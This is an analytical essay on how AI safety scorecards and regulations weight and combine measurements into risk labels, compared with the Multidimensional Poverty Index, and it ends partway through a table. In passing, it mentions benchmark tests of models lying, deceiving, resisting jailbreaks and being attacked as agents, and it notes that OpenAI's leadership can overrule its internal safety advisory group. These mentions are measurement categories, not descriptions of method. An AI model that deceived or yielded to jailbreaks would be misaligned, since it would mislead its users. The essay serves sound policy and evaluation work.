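The treatment of missing results also affects scores and ranks. Qwen3.6 Max has no score for agent attacks, and its average over the other five tests puts it fifth. It would rank fourth if it had matched the best model on the missing test, and seventh if it had matched the worst. Similarly, the grading sheet for HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, shows 0.00 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of social bias, but the model's average of 0.87 is the mean of the other four tests. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70.

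The Risk Index ranks models but doesn't assign labels, so a reader who wants to know whether a score of 34.8 is safe enough has to choose a cutoff.

### SaferAI's ratings: an average with published weights

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, publishes every weight it uses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's 65 criteria to the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which set out how each company will handle catastrophic risks from its models. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion, and a phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment.

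The weights form a tree. Four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) have 25 per cent each. Each dimension divides into parts with their own weights, and most of the parts divide again. Anthropic's score for risk identification, for instance, comes from three parts. It got 37.5 per cent for covering known risks (weight 40 per cent), nothing for looking for unknown ones (20 per cent) and about 28.5 per cent for modelling how risks could lead to harm (40 per cent):

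0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4

Averaged with 21, 41 and 49 per cent in the other three dimensions, this gives an overall score of 34 per cent.

Multiplying the weights along a branch gives the share of the total that depends on one criterion.

| Criterion | Weights along the branch | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The framework covers the risks known from the literature | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
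| The company's own staff search for unknown risks | 25% × 20% × 70% | 3.5% |
| The company will halt development if it cannot achieve the required controls | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
| Findings from adversarial testing feed into the risk models | 25% × 40% × 40% × 15% | 0.6% |

A framework with no commitment to halt development therefore loses at most 3.25 points out of 100. The reviewers of the AI Safety Index took this much more seriously, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Because the weights are published, critics can easily find this kind of disagreement, replace the 20 per cent with another number and recompute the scores.

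For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues take the higher of two scores rather than averaging them, so a company can earn full marks through strong outside verification even if its own evidence is weak. This makes sense where two practices serve the same purpose and a company needs only one.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon each had 18 per cent, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 51 per cent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The leading scores are close enough for small inconsistencies to matter. In the main results, OpenAI leads Meta on risk analysis by 28 to 27, but in the appendix Meta leads by 30 to 25.

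All of these scores rate companies on what they promise, not on whether they keep those promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests but released its Grok 4 model without a report on them. They check whether a company has set thresholds, but not whether the thresholds are low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

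The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers assign the grades. They graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-), whereas SaferAI ranked Meta higher. Different weights may partly explain the difference, but several companies had also rewritten their frameworks between the two assessments.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index: a count

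The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, has a simpler design. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a developer discloses, for example about its training data or the computing power it used, and the developer gets one point for each yes. Counting the noes instead gives an Alkire-Foster deprivation score in which each indicator has a weight of 0.01, so a developer with 58 points has 42 shortfalls and a deprivation score of 0.42. The index has no overall cutoff, so it doesn't classify any developer as opaque.

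Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. It also reports large gaps in what companies disclose about training data, computing resources and the effects of their models after release. The researchers revised the indicators and added companies for 2025, so the 18-point fall is not due only to companies disclosing less. MPI results are also hard to compare over time when successive surveys cover different indicators.

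Yes-or-no scoring leaves less room for judgement, since a reviewer does not have to tell a B from a C+. It also ignores quality, so a company that describes a reckless practice gets the same point as one that describes a careful one. That is reasonable in a measure of transparency, but it would be a serious fault in a measure of safety.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: points, a discount and four levels

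Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. The result determines how much peer review and human involvement the system requires. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

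| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |

The point values do the work of weights. Data counts for slightly more than impact, the area that covers rights, health, economic interests and whether a decision is reversible. The total, as a percentage of 169, falls into one of four levels:

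- **Level I**, little to no impact: 0 to 25 per cent
- **Level II**, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- **Level III**, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- **Level IV**, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent

No single area carries enough points to put a system at Level III. A system with every possible point for impact and none elsewhere would score 31 per cent and count as moderate. Real systems will usually score points in several areas, but this extreme case shows how far low scores on data and project management can lower the overall score of a system that severely affects people.

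Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask about mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of these points, the assessment deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. Otherwise, the risk score stays the same.

Suppose a department wants to automate part of a benefits programme. The project gets 10 points, the system 8, the algorithm 9, the decision 6, the impact 30 and the data 27, for a total of 90. The discount begins at 62 mitigation points, because 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6.

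| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mitigation maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Risk score before the discount | 90 | 90 |
| Deduction | 0 | 13.5 |
| Final score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of 169 | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| **Level** | **III (high)** | **II (moderate)** |

The 62nd mitigation point removes 13.5 points of risk and lowers the level, but another 15 points would have no further effect. The high threshold prevents a department from lowering its risk level with one or two easy measures, but it also makes the 62nd point far more valuable than any other. The discount can lower the level only of systems whose raw scores are fairly close above a boundary. A Level III project can drop to Level II only if its raw score is no more than about 59 per cent, and a project above roughly 89 per cent stays at Level IV regardless of mitigation.

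According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the level can change only through a new assessment with updated information, so later carrying out the measures that the rules require does not lower it by itself. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before they put the system into use. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing an answer can lower a system's apparent risk. The original MPI treated unasked questions the same way.

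### AILuminate: grades relative to a reference model

AILuminate is a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. The official version of its safety test gives a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts in each language the test covers, spanning twelve categories of hazard. Other AI models score each answer 0 or 1 according to whether it violates the benchmark's standard. The share of violations determines the grade, and there is no fixed number of points that a chatbot must reach.

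| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | more than 3 times that of the reference model |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times, up to 3 times |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times |
| Excellent | less than 0.1 per cent of all answers |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines the reference as a composite of the two models that do best on the test among those with freely available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Only the "Excellent" grade has an absolute cutoff. If the reference model violates the standard in 1 per cent of its answers, a chatbot that violates it in 2.5 per cent is graded Fair. If better small models bring the reference down to 0.8 per cent, the same chatbot becomes Poor without having changed. The poverty equivalent would be a line set at a fraction of a country's average income, which rises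 as the country gets richer.

MLCommons gives each system a grade for every hazard and an overall grade, both of which depend on the percentage of violating answers. Because the overall grade pools the answers, good results for some hazards can offset a bad result for another. Suppose the reference model has a violation rate of 1 per cent for every hazard, and each hazard has the same number of prompts. A chatbot with a rate of 0.1 per cent for eleven hazards and 4 per cent for the twelfth has an overall rate of 0.43 per cent. It is graded Very Good overall but Poor for the twelfth hazard, which might be weapons of mass destruction. The grades by hazard are therefore as necessary as the MPI's breakdown by indicator.

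The cutoffs have changed since the trial version, 0.5. In that version, described in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, the worst class was called "High Risk" and began at four times the reference. The worst class is now called "Poor" and begins at three times the reference. MLCommons also defined the reference differently in the trial, as the worst rate among three small models for each hazard. Five of the 14 anonymous systems in the trial were rated High Risk. However, MLCommons warned readers not to take the results as real safety signals, and noted that a good result shows only that the test has found no critical weakness.

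The grade also depends on the kind of prompt. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good under ordinary use, but that their defences weakened under deliberate attack. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, still in draft, and does not include its results in the safety grade.

### Single triggers: OpenAI's thresholds and the EU's list

In their own safety frameworks, AI companies judge each kind of risk separately instead of adding them up. Stelling and colleagues describe the logic as if-then rules: if a measure of danger reaches its threshold, the protection against that danger must reach a matching threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works this way. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), OpenAI monitors its models for "High" and "Critical" capabilities in tracked categories, including cybersecurity.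 A model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity cannot offset that by being harmless in biology, so in Alkire-Foster terms the framework uses the union rule.

A single trigger needs no weights, so the result depends on the list of categories and their thresholds. A danger missing from the list cannot trigger anything, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had a real process for discovering new kinds of risk. Thresholds are often defined by words such as "severe", which people can interpret differently. The AI Safety Index's reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and that the company's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

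The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high risk if its intended purpose matches any one entry on a list, with no score calculated. The list spans eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, migration and essential services such as credit. A separate rule covers AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety check.

The Act then narrows the list through exemptions. A listed system is not high risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it does one of the following:

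- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- does preparatory work for an assessment

A listed system that profiles people cannot use these exemptions. Software that only converts job applications into a standard format could be exempt, but software that ranks applicants by their personal traits could not. The provider first judges whether an exemption applies, so applying the rule takes more judgement than checking the list.

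The Act's obligations on listed uses were originally due to start in August 2026. The Center for AI Safety reported in late 2025 that the European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules until 2027, after objections from the United States and the technology industry.

### The rules side by side

| Instrument | What goes in | Weights | How results combine | Where the label falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
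| Global MPI | ten indicators, each coded 0 or 1 | fixed, equal across three dimensions | weighted count of deprivations | poor at 1/3, severely poor at 1/2 |
| AI Safety Index | letter grades from experts who read 37 indicators | reviewers' own within domains, equal across six domains | average | letter grades; F below 0.7 points |
| Risk Index | six test scores from 0 to 100 | equal | average | none |
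| SaferAI's ratings | 65 criteria scored from 0 to 100% | fixed and published | weighted average, with some either-or criteria | none |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 yes-or-no indicators | equal | count | none |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions | point values of the answers | sum, less 15% if mitigation reaches 80% | four levels; "high" from 51% |
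| AILuminate | answers to 12,000 prompts, each a violation or not | number of prompts in each hazard category | overall violation rate | five grades, four of them relative to a reference model |
| Preparedness Framework | evidence of capability in each tracked category | none | any one category is enough | High and Critical thresholds |
| EU AI Act | intended use of the system | none | any one listed use is enough, subject to exemptions | high risk or not |

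## Where weights come from and what they mean

Weights set the exchange rate between one measurement and another. If a scorecard averages two test scores, with a weight of 0.6 on resistance to jailbreaks and 0.4 on factual accuracy, a chatbot that loses 2 points on jailbreak resistance can make up the loss by gaining 3 points on accuracy. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) surveys eight ways of setting weights and concludes that each should ultimately be judged by whether the exchange rates it produces are reasonable.

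The exchange rate depends on the scale as well as the weights. If every chatbot scores between 80 and 100 on facts, the maker may stretch that range to 0 to 100. Each original point on facts then counts for five, so a gain of 0.6 original points is enough to offset the loss on jailbreaks, although the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4.

Weights are easier to justify in a deprivation count than in an average. Alkire and colleagues call the weights in an average "precision weights" because they have to be right for every possible change, from 10 to 11 as much as from 90 to 91. The MPI's weights only compare having one hardship with having another, but somebody still has to decide that the death of a child counts three times as much as an earth floor.

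### Equal weights

Most makers of composite indices use equal weights. Some believe that their dimensions are equally important, while others say that they have no reliable basis for any other choice. The second argument is weakened by the fact that equal weights imply exchange rates between dimensions that are as definite as those implied by any other weights. Decancq and Lugo quote the economists Chowdhury and Squire, who call equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong".

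What "equal" means also depends on how the maker groups the indicators. The MPI could divide its weight equally in several ways:

| Equal shares for | Child mortality | Cooking fuel | All six living standards indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| three dimensions (the actual MPI) | 1/6 | 1/18 | 1/3 |
| four dimensions, with living standards split into two groups of three | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| ten separate indicators | 1/10 | 1/10 | 3/5 |

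In the actual index, a child's death counts as much as three material hardships. If living standards were split into two dimensions, it would count as much as one and a half, and if all ten indicators had equal weight, it would count as much as one, such as cooking with charcoal. Merging health and education into a single dimension would produce the same weights as splitting living standards. Merging domains would also change the weights in the AI Safety Index. If the Future of Life Institute combined risk assessment with safety frameworks, two closely related domains, five domains would remain and the weight of existential safety would rise from 16.7 to 20 per cent, even though nobody had decided that it mattered more.

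Alkire and colleagues pass on the economist Tony Atkinson's advice to choose items of roughly equal importance. Equal weights are then defensible, but someone still has to judge importance when choosing the items. That choice is itself a form of weighting, since any item left out has a weight of zero.

### Asking experts or the public

Experts can set weights by dividing 100 points among the dimensions, or by comparing two dimensions at a time and stating how much more important one is. Decancq and Lugo describe a European index of active citizenship for which 27 specialists divided up points, and its makers used the median answers. Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to weight the Human Development Index (HDI), UNDP's index of life expectancy, education and income. The average answer did not differ statistically from equal weights. This partly supports equal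 weights, although strong disagreements in opposite directions can also average out to equal weights.

Choosing the experts is difficult because virologists would probably weight the dangers of a chatbot very differently from discrimination lawyers. Even a balanced panel imposes its priorities on people who may not share them, which Decancq and Lugo call paternalism.

Weights can instead come from public surveys. The research behind *Poor Britain* counted an item as a necessity if at least half of respondents thought every adult should be able to afford it. The Swedish sociologist Björn Halleröd later used the percentage as the weight, so an item that 90 per cent of people called necessary counted three times as much as one that 30 per cent did. Public discussion can improve on a survey because people hear each other's reasons. Alkire and colleagues consider it close to ideal, but only when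 participants are well informed and on an equal footing. They also cite the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who warn that people may misjudge hardships they have never experienced. That warning matters for AI because few people have any experience to draw on when comparing a system that helps someone make a dangerous virus with one that leaks personal data.

Another method infers the weights from how satisfied people say they are with their lives. A statistical model estimates how strongly each dimension, such as health or income, is related to satisfaction, and the estimates serve as weights. *Alternative weighting structures for multidimensional poverty assessment* applies this method to people over 50 in ten European countries, within the Alkire-Foster framework. Its results held up when the analysis allowed for people using the rating scale differently. But the method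 needs an overall outcome to compare the dimensions with, and AI safety has no equivalent of life satisfaction. Recorded incidents could serve as the outcome for common harms, but hardly for catastrophes that have not happened.

### Letting the data decide

Statistical methods set weights without relying on anyone's opinion. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) lists arbitrary weights, including those based on the opinions of researchers or survey respondents, among the main drawbacks of composite indices.

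The simplest data-driven rule gives more weight to rarer deprivations, on the theory that people feel a lack more keenly when most others do not share it. One version sets the weight in proportion to the share of people who are not deprived. This sensibly gives little weight to lacking luxuries that few people have, such as caviar for breakfast. Applied to AI, the rule could do harm, because it would give less weight to a danger when more developers neglected it. In the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, five of the eight models scored above 90 on the virology test, where a high score is bad. If a score above 90 counted as a shortfall, virology would get a weight proportional to 3/8, while a test on which only one model fell short would get a weight proportional to 7/8.

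Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted combination of indicators that captures the most variation between units. Analysts often use it to handle overlapping indicators. It gives low weights to indicators that are unrelated to the rest, though these may measure something important that the others miss. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) therefore accepts such methods only where all the indicators are imperfect measures of one underlying thing.

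AI safety tests do not seem to meet this condition. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the rankings from safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Correlations from a handful of models can also arise by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares a test of whether a model recognises harmless behaviour with a test of whether it refuses harmful tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of -0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18. Weights calculated from the nine companies in a typical scorecard could easily reflect a similar chance correlation.

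There is also an objection in principle, for which Decancq and Lugo invoke David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. The spread of test scores is a fact about models, but a larger sample could not show how bad it is to help somebody make a virus.

### Benefit-of-the-doubt weights

A company with a low score may complain that the index reflects somebody else's priorities. Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting addresses this complaint by giving each company the weights that suit it best. For any set of weights, the method divides the company's weighted score by the highest score any company gets with those weights. It keeps the best result across all possible weights, so the maximum is 1.

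Suppose two chatbots take two tests:

| | Jailbreaks resisted | Good answers in Swahili | Average with equal weights | Most favourable weights | Benefit-of-the-doubt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 90% | 30% | 60 | all on jailbreaks | 90/90 = 1 |
| Chatbot Y | 50% | 60% | 55 | all on Swahili | 60/60 = 1 |

Both systems get a perfect score of 1, although X handles Swahili badly and half of all jailbreaks succeed against Y. If Y had managed only 27 per cent in Swahili, it would have been worse than X on both tests. Its best weights would still put everything on Swahili, but its score would be 0.9, which is its 27 per cent divided by X's 30. A score below 1 therefore means that a system trails some other system whatever the weights, so its result is hard to blame on the choice of weights.

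*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) applies the method to how efficiently organisations use AI models. Seven of the 39 organisations in the sample got a perfect score, several of them with nearly all the weight on one of the three metrics.

Makers can prevent this by setting a minimum for each weight, but the choice of minimum affects the result. In the example, if each test must have a weight of at least 0.4, Y keeps its perfect score, because 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56, while X gets only 54. If the minimum is 0.45, X leads by 57 to 55.5, and Y's score falls to 0.97. Choosing the minimum therefore requires the judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

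Decancq and Lugo mainly object that a unit's best dimension may be its easiest rather than its most important. For a high-risk label, the method also gives the benefit of the doubt to the wrong party, because the people exposed to a chatbot's failures did not choose its strengths. A cautious regulator might prefer each unit's *least* favourable weights, which would give X a score of 30/60, or 0.50, and Y a score of 50/90, or 0.56, so Y would rank ahead of X.

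### Ravallion's objection to the MPI

Soon after the MPI's launch, Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research department, publicly objected to it in *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index* (2010). He agreed that poverty involves more than low consumption but objected to combining its different parts in one index, which he compared to adding apples and oranges without knowing their prices. A household spending survey can add rice to shoes because both have a price, and economic theory states the conditions under which market prices are the right weights. No such theory exists for the MPI. Its weights imply that losing a child is no worse than living on an earth floor, cooking over a wood fire and owning no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. Ravallion thought many people would reject this if it were spelled out.

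He had found similar problems in the HDI. By his calculation in *Mashup Indices of Development*, the 2010 formula valued an extra year of life expectancy at about 51 cents of income per person in Zimbabwe and at almost $9,000 in the richest countries. This was an unintended result of the way the formula multiplied life expectancy, education and income together.

Alkire (2010) replied the next day, in *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, that illiteracy and early death may have no price, but leaving them out would give them a weight of zero, which does not seem right either. Researchers have estimated some of these prices, such as the value of a longer life and the earnings that schooling brings. According to Decancq and Lugo, few indices of well-being use them, and Sen and Foster consider even good estimates unsuitable for comparing how well people live.

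Her second argument was that the method exists to find the people who suffer several deprivations at once, which separate national rates cannot do. Alkire, Foster and Santos (2011) took up the point in the title of a later reply to Ravallion, *Where did identification go?*

Alkire denied that the MPI hides its value judgements, because the weights are public and anyone who dislikes them can propose others and recalculate the index. She cited Sen, who sees public argument about weights as a merit of such indices.

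Ravallion shows that publishing a weight does not justify it. The MPI's makers had practical reasons for weighting the dimensions equally, including simplicity and the survey of development researchers, but these reasons don't justify counting a child's death as equal to three material deprivations. He also doubts that one set of weights can suit everybody, since access to a school matters more to a household with children. However, the criticism that the trade-offs are hidden applies much more to the HDI than to the MPI. Working out the value the HDI gives to a year of life in Zimbabwe takes calculus. Finding the MPI's trade-offs takes only simple arithmetic, since three material deprivations at one-eighteenth each add up to the one-sixth given to a child's death.

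Alkire and her co-authors show that a measure of overlapping deprivations needs data on the same households, and that some rule has to turn the overlaps into a label. Ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations, too many for a ministry to judge one by one. This is a reason to use weights, but it doesn't support the particular weights the MPI uses. Openness to criticism hasn't led to much revision either. Ravallion noted in 2011 that the HDI had weighted its three components equally for 20 years, and the MPI still weights its dimensions equally, as it did when it began in 2010.

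In *On multidimensional indices of poverty* (2011), Ravallion proposed using several indices instead of one, and argued that where weights are unavoidable, they should match the choices that well-informed poor people would make. But a minister with one budget must still divide it between clinics and schools, so using several indices postpones the weighing and leaves it to the minister. The minister may be the right person to do it, if accountable and familiar with local circumstances. A regulator who has to decide whether a legal duty applies to an AI system cannot postpone the weighing.

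### Why a stated weight differs from real influence

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, they would not show how much each measurement affects the result of an average. Suppose three chatbots take two tests with equal weights:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot P | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Chatbot Q | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| Chatbot R | 74 | 20 | 47 |

The final order matches test 2 and reverses test 1. The scores on test 1 differ so little that the order would change only if test 1 had a weight above 0.9375.

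Correlation has a similar effect. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work. They measure each item's influence by its squared correlation with the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. If publications have seven times the variance of each other item and nothing is correlated, publications have an influence of 0.78 and the others 0.11 each. (The paper misprints 0.11 as 0.016, but the three influences must add up to 1 when the items are uncorrelated.) The dean can correct this by rescaling all three items to have the same spread. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66 and publications only 0.23. A professor could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, although their weights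 are equal.

Paruolo and colleagues found such gaps in real indices. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 per cent but about 9 per cent of the total influence. Changing the weights often cannot fix the problem. In most of the indices they studied, correlations between the items meant that no set of positive weights would have given every item its intended importance.

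The same measure can be applied to the Risk Index, which gives each of its six tests a weight of one-sixth. Across the seven models in the table above with complete scores, the squared correlation between a test's score and the average is 0.90 for miscalibration (overconfidence on exam questions), 0.61 for virology, 0.59 for agent attacks, 0.45 for lying, 0.44 for deception and 0.02 for harmful acts (conduct in adventure games). Seven models are too few for precise figures, but miscalibration predicts a model's average far better than harmful acts do.

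When an index counts deprivations, an indicator's weight still differs from its influence, because common deprivations contribute more to M0 than rare ones of equal weight. Spread above the cutoff no longer affects the score, because achievement beyond the cutoff does not count.

### Overlapping tests and private weights

If an AI scorecard includes two tests that measure nearly the same thing, that thing counts twice. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) examined 12 benchmarks for models that reason about physical space, a skill that robots need. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models very similarly, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. When they replaced each pair with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing to objects in an image, rose nine places because pointing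 no longer counted twice.

They do not claim that the new ranking is correct, and merging correlated results is not always right. Two tests of pointing measure the same skill. Hunger and missed schooling may also go together, but a child who suffers both is worse off than a child who suffers one, so the MPI is right to count both. Correlation alone cannot show whether two results measure one problem twice or two problems that tend to occur together, so an evaluator has to judge which is the case.

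A test's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures either. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy, a common measure of social bias, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. A scorecard that used it to represent fairness would partly reward general ability.

These checks require weights that outsiders can see. In the AI Safety Index, each reviewer weighs the evidence within a domain privately, so outsiders can't tell how many failed safety tests count as much as one serious lawsuit. Ravallion's complaint about hidden trade-offs applies far more strongly here than to the MPI, and Alkire's answer, that critics can recalculate with other weights, does not work within a domain. Private judgement does let reviewers respond to a scandal that a formula would not cover. The institute could keep most of this flexibility by asking reviewers to divide 100 points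 among the indicators before they read the evidence, and publishing the averages without names. Readers would then know the usual trade-off and could ask for an explanation when the grades departed from it.

### Fixing weights in advance

Fixed weights make it possible to compare results over time. A company that scores 80 on one test and 40 on another two years in a row averages 60 in both years with equal weights. If the scorecard's maker changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 in the second year, the average rises to 68 even though the company's test scores are the same. Decancq and Lugo point out that this problem is inherent in data-driven weights, because they change whenever the data do.

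Fixing the weights before the results are known also makes it harder to choose weights that favor a particular system. In the benefit-of-the-doubt example, X has the higher average when jailbreaks have a weight above 3/7, and Y does when the weight is lower. A scorecard maker who had already seen the scores could decide which chatbot should rank higher, then find a respectable argument for weights that produce that result.

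Fixed weights make a scorecard slow to respond to new hazards. A scorecard designed for chatbots that only answer questions would give no weight to attacks on AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, until its next revision. Sen opposes permanent weights because public discussion can change what people value, and a fixed list discourages that discussion. Weights can also depend on a measure's purpose. In an example from Alkire and colleagues, a region with good schools and terrible roads might give education more weight in a long-term measure of poverty but roads more weight in a plan for the next few years.

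Their compromise is to fix the weights for a period, such as a decade, then update them. A decade is far too long for AI, where a test can become outdated within a year or two, but the principle works with shorter periods. A scorecard's maker could announce the weights for the next two editions in advance, report any new hazard separately until the revision, and publish one edition under both the old and new weights. Readers could then see how much of any change in the results came from the companies and how much from the new weights.

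## How weights and cutoffs move systems across the high-risk line

New weights can change who is poor without changing how many people are poor. Suppose two households of the same size have different hardships:

- Household E cooks with wood, shares a toilet, fetches water from a river, and has an earth floor and no electricity. Everyone is healthy and has had enough schooling, and the family owns a telephone and a bicycle.
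- Household F has an undernourished child and lost another child two years ago. It lacks nothing else on the MPI's list.

With the MPI's weights, only F is poor. Suppose a government instead uses the four-dimension version from the previous section, which gives living standards half the weight (1/12 per indicator) and health and education a quarter each (1/8 per indicator).

| | MPI weights | Living standards at 50% |
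|---|---|---|
| E: five living standards deprivations | 5/18 = 0.28, not poor | 5/12 = 0.42, **poor** |
| F: both health deprivations | 2/6 = 0.33, **poor** | 2/8 = 0.25, not poor |

The headcount ratio is one-half in both columns, so a ministry that tracked only this figure would see no change, even though any help for the poor would now go to the other family. M0 rises from 0.17 to 0.21, but the increase doesn't show that the two families switched places.

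### Nine AI companies and one cutoff

The same arithmetic works on the summer 2026 grades of the AI Safety Index. The recalculations in this section are original illustrations, not findings of the Future of Life Institute.

The six domains take the place of the MPI's ten indicators. Suppose that any grade below C- is a shortfall. Each domain has a weight of 1/6, and a company counts as high risk if its deprivation score is at least 1/3, which means at least two shortfalls.

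| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | no |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | no |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | no |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | **yes** |
| Z.ai | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | **yes** |
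| Alibaba Cloud | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | **yes** |
| xAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **yes** |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **yes** |
| Mistral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **yes** |

Six of the nine companies are high risk, and their average score is 0.92, so M0 is 6/9 × 0.92 = 0.61.

With these weights, the overall cutoff, k, hardly matters. No company scores between 1/6 and 5/6, so any k above 1/6 and up to 5/6 puts the same six companies in the high-risk group. The 0/1 coding gives a D+ and an F the same value, so Meta and Z.ai tie even though Meta's overall grade is higher.

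### A heavier weight on existential safety

Existential safety is the only domain in which all nine companies fall short. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit safety strategy and did better than the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Someone who considers loss of control over AI the most serious danger on the list could reasonably double the domain's weight to 1/3, leaving 2/15 for each of the other five domains.

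If existential safety has a weight of 1/3, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score exactly 1/3, and all nine companies are high risk. If its weight is 0.30 and the other domains have 0.14 each, those three companies score 0.30, and the number of high-risk companies falls back to six. The grades don't change, and few people could explain why existential safety should count for 33 per cent of the total rather than 30.

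As the weight rises from 1/6 to just below 1/3, M0 increases only from 0.611 to 0.622. At 1/3 it jumps to 0.733, because the leaders' shortfalls, which censoring had set to zero, now enter the total. Rounding the weight to 0.33 while leaving k at 1/3 would accidentally clear three companies.

Most other changes of weight do nothing to the labels. With the same minimum grade and k at one-third, only four results are possible, whatever weights the six domains have:

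| Weights | High-risk companies |
|---|---|
| existential safety at 1/3 or more | all nine |
| safety frameworks above 2/3 | five (Meta drops out) |
| current harms above 2/3 | four (Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud drop out) |
| anything else | the original six |

Meta, for example, has an acceptable grade only in safety frameworks, so its score is 1 minus the weight of that domain. It avoids the high-risk label only if safety frameworks carry more than two-thirds of the total weight, which hardly anyone would propose. People who disagree about the weights of governance and information sharing may therefore still assign the same labels, but a small difference in the weight of existential safety can change whether the three leaders count as high risk.

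### Moving the minimum grade

The scorecard's deprivation cutoff is the minimum grade required in each domain. If a C- also counts as a shortfall, Google DeepMind falls short in governance as well as existential safety. With equal weights, its score rises to exactly one-third, and it becomes the seventh high-risk company. OpenAI stays below the high-risk line because its governance grade is a C, one step higher.

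The table below moves the minimum grade through seven positions, always with equal weights.

| Grades that count as a shortfall | High risk at k = 1/3 | High risk at k = 1/2 | M0 at k = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 5 | 4 | 0.31 |
| D- and lower | 6 | 5 | 0.48 |
| D and lower | 6 | 5 | 0.56 |
| D+ and lower | 6 | 6 | 0.61 |
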